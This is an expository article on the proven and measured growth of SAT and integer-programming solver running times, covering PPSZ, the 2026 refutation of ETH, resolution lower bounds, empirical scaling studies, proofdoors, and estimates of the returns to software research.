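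The best bounds come from PPSZ, a method named after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. As Jiang and Cai (2026) describe in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT*, it goes through the variables in random order, setting a variable if a small set of clauses already implies its value and guessing otherwise. When a formula has only one solution, the clauses force each variable with probability at least about 2 − 2 ln 2, or 61%. PPSZ then guesses only about 39% of the variables, and each guess is right half the time. A formula with n variables therefore takes about 2^(0.386n) attempts, or 1.307^n.

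The proof was harder for formulas with many solutions, and Timon Hertli didn't reach the same base for them until 2011, in *3-SAT Faster and Simpler*. That paper also gives most of the history in the table. The last column ignores constant and polynomial factors.

| Result | Growth base | Variables within 10¹² steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all assignments | 2 | 40 |
| PPSZ, first general bound, 1998 | 1.3633 | 89 |
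| Schöning's random walk | 1.3333 | 96 |
| Iwama and Tamaki, 2004 | 1.32373 | 99 |
| Hertli, Moser and Scheder | 1.32065 | 99 |
| Hertli, 2011 | 1.30704 | 103 |
| Jiang and Cai, 2026 | 1.307031578 | 103 |

From 1998 to 2011, the guaranteed size at this budget rose by 14 variables. For a formula with 100 variables, the same progress amounts to a speed-up of about 70 times. Progress has since almost stopped for formulas with any number of solutions. Jiang and Cai improve on the previous analysis of the original PPSZ method only in the eighth decimal place, which adds about five millionths of a variable to the guaranteed size. They improve only the guarantee and leave the method unchanged, so a PPSZ program runs no faster than before.

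PPSZ also has proven limits. Jiang and Cai cite work by Pudlák, Scheder and Talebanfard, who built formulas with clauses of length k on which PPSZ needs roughly 2^((1 − 2/k)n) attempts. With clauses of length 20, that is 2^(0.9n), not much better than trying all 2^n assignments.

### P versus NP and the exponential time hypotheses

All these bounds are upper limits on the work required, so they leave open whether SAT needs exponential time. The best-known form of that question is P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so P = NP would mean that SAT has a polynomial-time method. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated 3 December 2026, the theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect AI to settle it soon.

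In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The permanent is a sum of products of a matrix's entries, like the determinant but without minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof rules out computing the permanent of an n × n matrix with polynomially many additions and multiplications. The proven minimum number of operations grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential, while the best known method takes about 2^n operations.

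The same gap matters for SAT, because a proof that P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial running time but not, for example, one of n^(log₂ n) steps. With that running time and a budget of 10¹² steps, a thousandfold speed-up would raise the solvable size from 80 to 133, compared with 40 to 50 for a running time of 2^n steps. Justifying the formula c·b^n therefore takes a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

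Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that there is a constant δ > 0 such that no method solves every 3-SAT formula in 2^(δn) steps. If it is true, researchers could keep lowering the growth base, but never below 2^δ, which is more than 1. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) adds that the best possible base gets arbitrarily close to 2 as the clauses become longer. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, a survey from January 2026, still treats both as standard assumptions.

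Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released methods that solve k-SAT, in which clauses have at most k alternatives, for any fixed k. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time as

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

apart from a polynomial factor. The O hides a constant. OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of only 18 pages, as John Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

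The exponent now grows a little more slowly than n, so the growth base falls towards 1 as formulas get larger, but extremely slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the base would still be 2 for a formula with 65,536 variables, and it would not reach 1.307 until the formula had about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

The decline is slow because of how Anthropic's method works. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the method as turning the formula into a network of K tables, with every pair of tables sharing a string of bits. The task is to multiply matching entries and add up the products over all possible strings. The method rewrites the matching conditions as a signed sum of simpler terms, merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the result. Each extra level squares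 the number of tables required but reduces the exponent by a factor of only √2. After l levels, K is about 2^(2^l) and the exponent has fallen by a factor of 2^(l/2), which equals √(log K) and produces the square root in the running time.

Majdoddin also calculated the input size at which the method would overtake the best earlier ones. For general 3-SAT, the original version needed about 2^(2.2·10¹²) variables, and his improvements reduced this to an estimated 2^(8.6·10⁹). He argues that better constants will not bring this down to a practical size, because no method in the broad class he analysed can overtake the earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster version tries all assignments on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. 1.307^n therefore remains a fair description of the best general guarantee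 at every size a computer could store, even though it is wrong in the limit.

Most of the theory built on ETH survives in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new methods do not contradict this hypothesis. If it also failed, speed-ups would increase the solvable size by noticeably more. With 2^√n steps, a thousandfold speed-up would raise the solvable size from about 1,600 to 2,500 variables at a budget of 10¹² steps, a gain of 56% instead of 25%.

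Some problems already behave this way. Known methods use the geometry of the plane to find the shortest tour of n points in 2^(O(√n)) steps, and Brunner and colleagues show that, under the older hypothesis, no method can lower the power of n in the exponent. For general travelling-salesman problems, the best guarantee is still about 2^n steps. The refutation of ETH does not help there because, as Fortnow explains, translating such a problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The new methods also require a limit on clause length, and it remains open whether SAT with clauses of any length has a method with a base below 2.

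### Bounds for integer programming

Integer programming can be harder to bound because each variable may take any whole-number value, not just 0 or 1. Ravi Kannan proved in 1987 that n^(O(n)) steps are enough for n variables. *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming* (Reis and Rothvoss, 2023) reduced this to (log 2n)^(O(n)) with a randomized method. This is still slightly worse than c·b^n because the base rises with n, though very slowly. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the base at 1,000 variables would be 1,000 under Kannan's bound and about 7.6 under the new one. A thousandfold speed-up would add less than one variable in the first case and about three in the second. For variables that can only be 0 or 1, trying all 2^n combinations gives a better bound than either.

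Other methods exploit a small number of constraints. *Even Faster Algorithms for Bounded Integer Programming* (2026) reports that Chen, Mao and Zhang solved problems with d constraints and coefficients up to N in about N^(2d) steps, plus the time to read the input and solve one LP. With coefficients up to 100, that is about 10⁸ steps for two constraints and 10⁴⁰ for ten. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of constraints instead of the number of variables.

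Theorists had evidence that the exponent 2d was close to the best possible. That evidence depended on the assumption that (min, +)-convolution, a basic operation on lists of numbers, takes nearly quadratic time. Like ETH, the assumption rested on the failure to find a faster method. Researchers have since found one, so the exponent can now fall below 2d, to as little as 1.5d if convolution becomes fast enough.

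### Resolution and the pigeonhole formulas

Researchers have proved exponential limits for particular methods without any such assumption. The classic case is Haken's 1985 theorem on resolution and the pigeonhole formulas. For n + 1 pigeons and n holes, these formulas have a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, clauses that give every pigeon a hole, and clauses that prevent any two pigeons from sharing one. With ten holes, there are 110 variables and 561 clauses.

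Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi simplified the proof in 1996 and showed that, for large n, any resolution proof that the formula has no solution contains at least 2^(n/20) clauses. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every such proof must contain a wide clause, one that involves a fixed share of all the possible placements.
2. Some single placement of a pigeon in a hole satisfies a fixed share of the wide clauses.
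3. If there were few wide clauses, placing a modest number of pigeons would satisfy all of them.
4. The rest of the proof would then show, without any wide clause, that the remaining pigeons do not fit into the remaining holes, which contradicts the first step.

The number of variables here is n(n + 1), so the bound is exponential only in the square root of that number. For other formulas, the shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with the number of variables itself. Alasdair Urquhart proved this in 1987 for certain formulas that require odd or even numbers of variables to be true, and Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1988 for random formulas with enough clauses.

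These limits apply to basic CDCL solvers, since each learned clause follows by resolution. If the shortest proof has a trillion clauses, no choice of restarts or guesses can avoid that work. Conversely, Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche showed that CDCL with frequent restarts can match the shortest resolution proof to within a polynomial factor, provided it makes the right guesses. Finding those guesses may be infeasible. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no method can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Better guessing rules could therefore still bring large gains on some formulas, but not on pigeonhole formulas.

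Stronger kinds of reasoning avoid this limit. Extended resolution can introduce new variables as abbreviations, and Stephen Cook used it in 1976 to give a short proof for the pigeonhole formulas. His proof reduces n + 1 pigeons in n holes to n pigeons in n − 1 holes by removing the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon left. New variables represent the resulting positions, and a few clauses define each variable. Repeating the reduction eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. The proof has on the order of n⁴ steps. Bounded variable addition, the technique behind the 2023 SAT Competition winner, also introduces new variables, but only where they shorten the formula.

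Symmetry breaking reaches the contradiction in about n steps by treating the holes as interchangeable. A cutting-plane proof reaches it by counting, and its length is polynomial in n. For three pigeons and one hole, let pᵢ be 1 if pigeon i is in the hole and 0 otherwise. The pairwise rules are p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, p₁ + p₃ ≤ 1 and p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1. Adding them and dividing by two gives p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1½, and since the sum must be a whole number, it is at most 1. Similar steps extend this bound to all n + 1 pigeons, so each hole holds at most one. Adding the bounds for the n holes gives at most n pigeons, but there are n + 1.

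### Exponential limits on branch and bound

Branch and bound without cuts has equally simple bad cases. Robert Jeroslow described one in 1974. Take an odd number n of variables that can be 0 or 1, and require

2x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2xₙ = n

No solution exists, because the left side is even and the right side is odd. But the LP can satisfy the equation by setting every variable to ½. After the solver fixes some variables, the LP can still reach the required total with fractions unless more than half of all the variables are fixed at 0 or more than half are fixed at 1. The solver must therefore fix at least (n + 1)/2 variables before it can discard any branch, whichever variables it picks, so the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) branches. With 101 variables, that is more than 2 × 10¹⁵.

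On this problem, a computer that is 1,000 times as fast can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. Yet dividing the equation by two shows that it has no solution for any odd n, because whole numbers cannot add up to the fraction n/2. The problem is hard only because the method cannot express this argument.

Stronger methods also have hard cases. Santanu Dey, Yatharth Dubey and Marco Molinaro showed in 2021 that some problems, including a travelling-salesman instance, need exponentially large search trees even when the solver can branch on sums of variables instead of single variables. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that certain formulas about graph colouring need exponentially long cutting-plane proofs. Nobody has proved that any family of formulas needs more than polynomially many steps in extended resolution. A proof that every proof system has such formulas would establish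 that P ≠ NP.

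## How running time grows in experiments

Proven bounds on running time describe the hardest problems of each size. To learn how running time grows on other problems, researchers run a solver on many instances of increasing size and fit a formula to the times. The growth they find ranges from exponential to linear, and the number of variables is a poor guide to how fast it will be.

### Random 3-SAT

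A generator of random 3-SAT formulas picks three different variables for each clause and negates each one with probability ½. At about 4.27 clauses per variable, half of the formulas have a solution. Nearly all do when the ratio is far lower, and almost none do when it is far higher. The change is more abrupt for larger formulas.

Formulas near this threshold take the longest. According to *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT*, a 2026 paper on the causes, formulas far below the threshold have so many solutions that a solver finds one with little branching. Far above it, conflicts appear after only a few guesses, so the search tree stays shallow. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, but a wrong guess may not cause a conflict until many guesses later. Formulas above the threshold are easy only by comparison, since their shortest resolution proofs still grow exponentially.

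*On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition* (Mu and Hoos, 2015) measured the median running times of six solvers at the threshold. Three were complete, meaning they can also prove that a formula has no solution. For each solver, Mu and Hoos fitted an exponential and a polynomial to the times on smaller formulas, then checked which one predicted the times on larger ones. The table shows this test for kcnfs, a complete solver, with the curves fitted to times on formulas with 200 to 400 variables. Times are in seconds, and the ranges are confidence intervals from the paper.

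| Variables | Measured median | Exponential prediction | Polynomial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 156 | 120–161 | 98–122 |
| 500 | 751 | 562–889 | 328–439 |
| 550 | 3,896 | 2,622–4,902 | 972–1,402 |

The polynomial, of degree about 12, still grew too slowly. The exponential had a base of 1.034, so the time rose about fivefold with every 50 variables. The other two complete solvers, both versions of a program called march, had bases of 1.032 and 1.033. All three bases are far below the best proven base of 1.307, which has to cover every 3-SAT formula.

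A later experiment gave almost the same base. In *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure* (2024), Brehm and Weggemans ran CaDiCaL on threshold formulas, half of which had a solution. The median time grew as 2^(0.0452n), a base of 1.032. On the formulas without a solution, the base was 1.037, slightly worse than the older solvers' base. CaDiCaL's developers aim mainly at industrial formulas, so solvers that specialize in random ones may have improved more. But the techniques used by the winners of the SAT competitions seem to have done little to slow the growth of running time on random 3-SAT.

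Mu and Hoos's other three solvers are incomplete and use only local search. On formulas that have a solution, their running times fit a polynomial of degree about 3. At 1,000 variables, the local-search solver WalkSAT took a median of 0.39 seconds. The polynomial fit had predicted 0.23 to 0.56 seconds, and the exponential fit 1.2 to 4.2 seconds. A few tests with up to 5,000 variables also agreed with polynomial growth. The complete solvers' running times grew exponentially, with a base of about 1.031, even on formulas that have a solution.

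It is unclear whether the polynomial growth continues at larger sizes. Pushak, Mu and Hoos, who describe the fitting method in *Empirical Scaling Analyzer*, warn that a term that dominates at small sizes can hide the eventual growth. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, a survey from October 2026, still treats average running times near the threshold as exponential. Results on random 4-SAT give some support for caution. Running times for one of the three local-search solvers fit an exponential with a base of about 1.02, and those for the other two fit an exponential in √n. For complete solvers, the base was higher, at about 1.1.

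The ratio of clauses to variables does not determine how hard a formula is. In *A New Class of Hard 3-SAT Instances*, Žnidarič (2005) generated formulas with exactly one solution and as few clauses as possible. These took longer to solve than threshold formulas, although their ratio was in the supposedly easy range. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) describes a local-search method for another hard type, formulas generated with a hidden solution. The method handles considerably larger formulas than earlier methods did, but in nearly all cases it still has to cross a barrier near the solution, and this barrier grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

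### Travelling-salesman tours through random points

The same fitting method gave a milder law for Concorde, the solver behind the largest tours that anyone has proved optimal. Hoos and Stützle (2014), in *On the empirical scaling of run-time for finding optimal solutions*, tested it on cities placed at random in a square. An exponential with a base of 1.003 fitted the smaller instances, but the larger ones ruled it out with 95% confidence. According to Pushak and colleagues, the better fit was

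a · 1.24^√n

where n is the number of cities and a is a constant. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 cities doubles √n from about 32 to 63, which multiplies the time by about 900. The rejected exponential would have multiplied it by about 8,000. The better fit has the same form as the proven bound for points in a plane.

Programs that look for the best tour without proving it optimal do better. The time EAX took to reach an optimal tour grew roughly as 1.12^√n, while LKH 2's time grew at a rate somewhere between an exponential in √n and a polynomial of degree 2.9. When researchers tuned LKH's settings automatically, the tuning program favoured settings that were fast on small instances but scaled worse to large ones, so a speed-up measured at one size can become a slowdown at another.

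### Factoring and hash functions

Cryptography supplies problems that are meant to have no exploitable structure. Hen (2026), in *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization*, multiplied two random primes and wrote the multiplication as a SAT formula in which only the product is known, so any solution gives the two primes. With primes of 8 to 27 binary digits (bits), each additional bit roughly doubled the median time of both Kissat and CaDiCaL. The median time reached about 10,000 seconds at 27 bits.

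Trying every possible factor also takes twice as long for each additional bit, and at 27 bits a simple program needs only about a second. So on these formulas, the solvers' running time grew no more slowly than that of exhaustive search, and they did far more work per candidate. The two solvers had nearly the same growth rate, which Hen attributes to the structure of multiplication rather than to either program. A low-order digit can affect distant digits through a long chain of carries.

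Attacks on hash functions show progress over a longer period. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits, and inverting it means finding a message that produces a given string. MD4, a hash function from 1990, computes its string in 48 steps, each mixing part of the message into the result so far. Nobody can invert the full function in practice, so researchers attack versions with fewer steps. The table gives the largest number of steps inverted by each year, based on *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (Zaikin, 2022) and *Inverting Step-Reduced SHA-1 and MD5 by Parameterized SAT Solvers* (Zaikin, 2024).

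| Year | MD4 (48 steps) | MD5 (64 steps) | SHA-1 (80 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 32 | – | – |
| 2007 | 39 | 26 | – |
| 2012 | 39 | 28 | 23 |
| 2022 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| 2024 | 43 | 29 | 24 |

Between 2012 and 2024, attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 advanced by one step each. In about the same period, the number of formulas that competition winners solved in the SAT Museum's anniversary set rose by a fifth.

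Progress on MD4 was faster because of an idea specific to it. In 1998 Hans Dobbertin required twelve of the intermediate values to equal a single constant. This excludes most of the messages that produce the given hash, but makes the remaining ones much easier to find. In 2007 researchers added a version of these constraints to a SAT formula and inverted 39 steps. Several later attempts at 40 steps failed. Zaikin varied the constraints systematically, combined them with cube-and-conquer and inverted 40 to 43 steps on a personal computer. Dobbertin's constraints do not work on MD5, which has a more secure design.

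The 2024 advance also needed more than a faster solver. Zaikin built 31 intermediate problems of increasing difficulty between each number of steps and the next. He tuned a CDCL solver on the easiest of these and then used it for cube-and-conquer. The table shows that general improvements in solvers helped very little here. It does not prove exponential growth, because nobody has fitted a growth law to the number of steps and the steps are not equally hard.

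### Formulas from hardware checking

Industrial formulas come in families too. In bounded model checking, engineers ask whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within K clock cycles. The formula contains one copy of the circuit's rules for each cycle, so a larger K gives a longer formula of the same kind. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) generated formulas for up to 100 cycles from each of 766 circuits. They ran CaDiCaL without its preprocessing, inprocessing and clause deletion, to isolate the core method, and repeated the experiment with a DPLL solver, which does not learn clauses.

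| Best-fitting growth | Families with CDCL | Families with DPLL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

With clause learning, only 19% of the families showed exponential growth. The comparison with DPLL suggests that clause learning changed the form of the growth on many circuits, which a constant-factor speed-up could not do. Turning clause deletion back on did not change the growth label of 730 families.

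These labels are less certain than Mu and Hoos's. Zhang and colleagues chose the curve that best fitted the measured times, gave the linear fit a small bonus, and did not test the curves on larger, held-out formulas. Timeouts cut some series short, and exponential growth might have appeared later in them. The circuits also come from a model-checking benchmark and may not represent other industrial uses.

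For one circuit, running time grew exponentially over odd values of K and linearly over even values. The formulas for neighbouring values of K describe the same circuit and are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

### Structural explanations

Brehm and Weggemans show that formulas of the same size can take very different times to solve depending on their structure. They generated 7-SAT formulas in which some variables occur much more often than others and certain variables tend to appear together. With no such structure, CaDiCaL's running time grew as 2^(0.466n). With the most structure they tested, it grew as only 2^(0.003n), although the ratio of clauses to variables was the same. The second exponent is uncertain because the times barely rose.

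Researchers have proposed several measures of the structure in industrial formulas. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, compared them on about 7,000 formulas. They asked how much of the variation in (the logarithm of) solving time each measure explains:

| Features in the model | Application formulas | Crafted formulas | SAGE formulas |
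|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses | 3% | 4% | 84% |
| With weak backdoors | 4% | 11% | 54% |
| With treewidth | 5% | 7% | 91% |
| With community structure | 6% | 22% | 86% |
| With backdoors that allow learning and restarts | 14% | 26% | 87% |
| Best combination tested | 29% | 57% | 93% |

The application formulas come from many industrial sources, and the crafted ones mostly encode mathematical puzzles. In both groups, the numbers of variables and clauses explain almost none of the variation in running time. Size is a good predictor for the SAGE formulas, which all come from one software-testing tool. Size can therefore help predict running time within one source of problems even if it doesn't across several. The rows are only roughly comparable, because some measures took too long to compute on many formulas.

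A strong backdoor is a set of variables such that, whatever values they take, unit propagation alone settles the rest of the formula. If a formula with a million variables has a strong backdoor of 20, a solver needs to try only 2^20, or about a million, combinations. A set is a weak backdoor if at least one choice of values for its variables lets unit propagation reach a solution. In Zulkoski and colleagues' application formulas, the weak backdoors they found contained 3% of the variables on average, compared with 11% in random formulas. Their search was not exhaustive, so smaller backdoors may exist. But 3% of 100,000 variables is 3,000, far too many to try every combination. A definition that lets the solver learn clauses and restart while it explores the backdoor is more realistic and predicts solving time somewhat better.

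Treewidth measures how far a formula's graph is from being a tree, which has a treewidth of 1. The graph has a point for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause. If the treewidth is small, a method that works through the graph piece by piece can solve the formula in time linear in its length, though exponential in the treewidth. CDCL does not work this way. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) cites easy formulas with large treewidth. Conversely, low treewidth would let a piece-by-piece method scale linearly on all the model-checking families, but CDCL took exponential time on 148 of them.

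**Community structure.** Variables often form groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure, modularity, is close to 1 when the groups are easy to separate. It averaged 0.75 in the application formulas and 0.14 in the random ones, so it distinguishes the two well, but it is much worse at predicting how long an industrial formula will take. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT stays NP-hard even for formulas with good community structure. Zhang and colleagues found high modularity in both their linear and their exponential families. A newer version of the measure, which looks for groups within groups, did not separate the two families either.

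In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and others found that a solver that guesses partly at random can take very different times on the same formula. These times can follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that a run lasts longer than t falls only as a power of t, so extremely long runs are not very rare. If a run has a 20% chance of finishing in one second and otherwise takes a million seconds, the average is 800,000 seconds. Restarting the solver every second reduces the average to five seconds. A common explanation is that lucky runs guess the backdoor variables early. The distribution explains why restarts work but is of little use for predicting running time, because measuring it requires solving the formula many times.

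### Proofdoors

The most recent explanation concerns what the solver learns as it works. Suppose a formula without a solution is cut into consecutive chunks, for example one for each clock cycle of a circuit. After working through the first few chunks, a solver could in principle replace them with a summary, a set of clauses about only those variables that also occur in the remaining chunks. The summary must follow from the earlier chunks and still contradict the remaining ones. A proofdoor is a sequence of such summaries, each derived from the previous one and the next chunk. If the summaries stay short, the solver can discard its earlier work and keep only the current summary, just as someone adding a long column of figures needs to remember only the running total.

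*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) proves that any formula with a small proofdoor has a resolution proof of polynomial size. For a proofdoor to count as small, each chunk must also have a simple structure, and each clause in a summary must depend on few clauses in the previous summary. An idealized CDCL solver can find the proof in polynomial time, but only if it makes the right guesses.

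In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the summaries usually stayed about the same size along the sequence in linear families and grew exponentially in most exponential ones. The researchers also checked whether CaDiCaL had learned clauses equivalent to each summary by the time it moved on to the next chunk. Among families where the check finished, CaDiCaL had done so in 102 of 133 linear families and 7 of 18 exponential ones with one way of computing summaries, and in 41 of 48 and 3 of 4 with another. The order of learning therefore did not clearly separate the two groups. Most checks on exponential families ran out of time, and some of these families might still have a small proofdoor that nobody computed.

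Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the clauses of linear families and the alternatives within each clause, which does not make the underlying problem harder. CaDiCaL then took about eight times as long on average. They could compute summaries for 184 of the shuffled families, and the total size of the summaries still grew linearly in only 28% of these. Industrial formulas are therefore easy partly because engineers' tools write them in an order that leads the solver to guess variables in a sensible sequence.

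So far, proofdoors can help explain running times after the fact but cannot be used to predict how long a new formula will take to solve. Finding a small proofdoor is NP-hard, and computing the summaries often took too long even for formulas that CaDiCaL could solve.

### What a thousandfold speed-up would add

If running time always grew exponentially with problem size, even a huge speed-up would add only a fixed amount to the size of the problems a solver could handle. To check this, the table applies the fitted laws to a solver that becomes 1,000 times as fast and has the same time as before.

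| Problem and solver | Growth law | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, Kissat | 1.98^d for d bits | 27 bits | 37 bits |
| Random 3-SAT, kcnfs | 1.034^n | 550 variables | 756 variables |
| Random cities, Concorde | 1.24^√n | 1,000 cities | 4,100 cities |
| Random cities, Concorde | 1.24^√n | 10,000 cities | 17,500 cities |
| Random cities, Concorde | 1.24^√n | 100,000 cities | 121,000 cities |
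| Random 3-SAT with a solution, WalkSAT | n^3.19 | 1,000 variables | 8,700 variables |
| Linear hardware families, CaDiCaL | n | 100 cycles | 100,000 cycles |

The sizes after the speed-up are extrapolations beyond the tested range, and the one in the last row is very far beyond it. But the laws differ too much for this to change the overall comparison.

The logarithmic reading is supported by results for factoring, complete solving of random 3-SAT, and the 148 hardware families whose running time grows exponentially. For the travelling-salesman problem with randomly placed cities, the gain follows the square of a logarithm, so each thousandfold speed-up adds more cities than the last, but a smaller percentage. The reading fails for the hardware families whose running time grows linearly or polynomially, which make up 78% of those tested, and for satisfiable random 3-SAT at the sizes tried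 so far.

Measuring problem size in variables can also mislead. Hen's formula for two 27-bit primes has about 490,000 variables before simplification, and the formula for 37-bit primes has 1.8 million. The thousandfold speed-up therefore more than triples the solvable size in variables but adds only ten bits to each prime. A random formula with 550 variables takes kcnfs over an hour, so solving ever larger formulas is weak evidence that solvers can handle harder problems.

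Research can therefore be a search through combinations without necessarily having logarithmic returns. Its returns depend on which of these families research problems resemble, and on whether new methods can move them from one growth law to another, as clause learning apparently did for many circuits.

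## Estimates of the returns to research effort

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) brought solver benchmarks into the debate about AI progress. Grace argues that once AI systems do AI research, their intelligence may improve as quickly as people or machines can improve the underlying algorithms. The history of other algorithms might show how fast that would be, and whether progress would speed up or slow down. Across the six areas, which include SAT, MIP, chess and factoring large numbers, better algorithms contributed from half as much as better hardware to about as much.

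For SAT, Grace compared solving times on 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The fastest solving time fell by an average of 35% in two years, so solvers became about 24% faster each year. Times fell more for formulas that had initially taken more than 100 seconds than for those that had taken less than a second. Grace's summary gives a lower range of 5% to 15% a year, but most of the averages in the detailed tables are above that range.

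The choice of problems can make progress look much faster. Marques-Silva, one of the developers of Grasp, collected a set of formulas to illustrate how far solvers had come. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, though it is unclear how much of the speedup came from newer computers. Another remained unsolved throughout. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than examples picked afterwards, and warns that the figure for MIP, a doubling of speed every year, may reflect this kind of selection. Koch and colleagues later measured a speedup of about 22% a year.

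These figures describe only the results of research. Grace found it much harder to measure the effort behind them, such as the hours people worked. Estimating the returns to research requires measures of both results and effort.

### The Jones law of motion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises the productivity of an economy. Economists have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicines, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software:

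(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

- A is efficiency, for example the number of problems a solver can finish in an hour on a given computer. The left side of the equation is its growth rate, such as 0.2 for 20% a year.
- I is research input, for example the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) determines how much extra input speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make efficiency grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it grow only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate some of each other's work.
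- β (beta) determines how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if I^λ grows as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of efficiency is r times that of research input. With r = 2, for example, if the number of researchers grows 5% a year, efficiency eventually grows about 10% a year. Permanently doubling research input eventually makes efficiency 2^r times what it would otherwise have been.

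### Why r = 1 is a threshold

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, a software improvement that halves the computing power each one needs doubles the number that can run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that research input is then proportional to efficiency. The growth rate therefore becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, so that r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is less than 1, each takes longer. The table shows examples with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year.

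| λ | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years. That can't happen, because progress eventually reaches the limits of computation and physics. The equation can describe an acceleration only while r stays above 1.

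The same argument does not apply to solvers, because a faster SAT solver can help engineers design chips but does not write the next SAT solver. Solvers matter to the debate as examples of software for which researchers can compare effort with results.

### Estimates for SAT and linear programming

Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated r for four areas of software. The last column gives a simpler estimate, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

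| Area | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.66 |

Efficiency in computer vision refers to the computing power needed to train a system to recognize images. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it refers to the amount of experience needed.

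Faster progress does not necessarily mean higher returns. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving, but its simple ratio implies that the number of vision researchers also nearly doubled every year. For SAT solvers, the ratio implies that research input grew by only about 8% a year, so r is high despite the slower progress.

For each of the four areas, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point, an average rate of progress, which is not enough to determine λ and β. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting assumptions put r between 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability. They acknowledge that the results depend on these assumptions and that a single data point cannot show whether the equation fits.

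**The speed of SAT progress.** Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time, which nobody had measured, from the abstract of the Time Leap Challenge, which states that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. They combined this with Moore's law, which they took to mean that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. But the Time Leap Challenge counted solved formulas and did not calculate an average speed-up.

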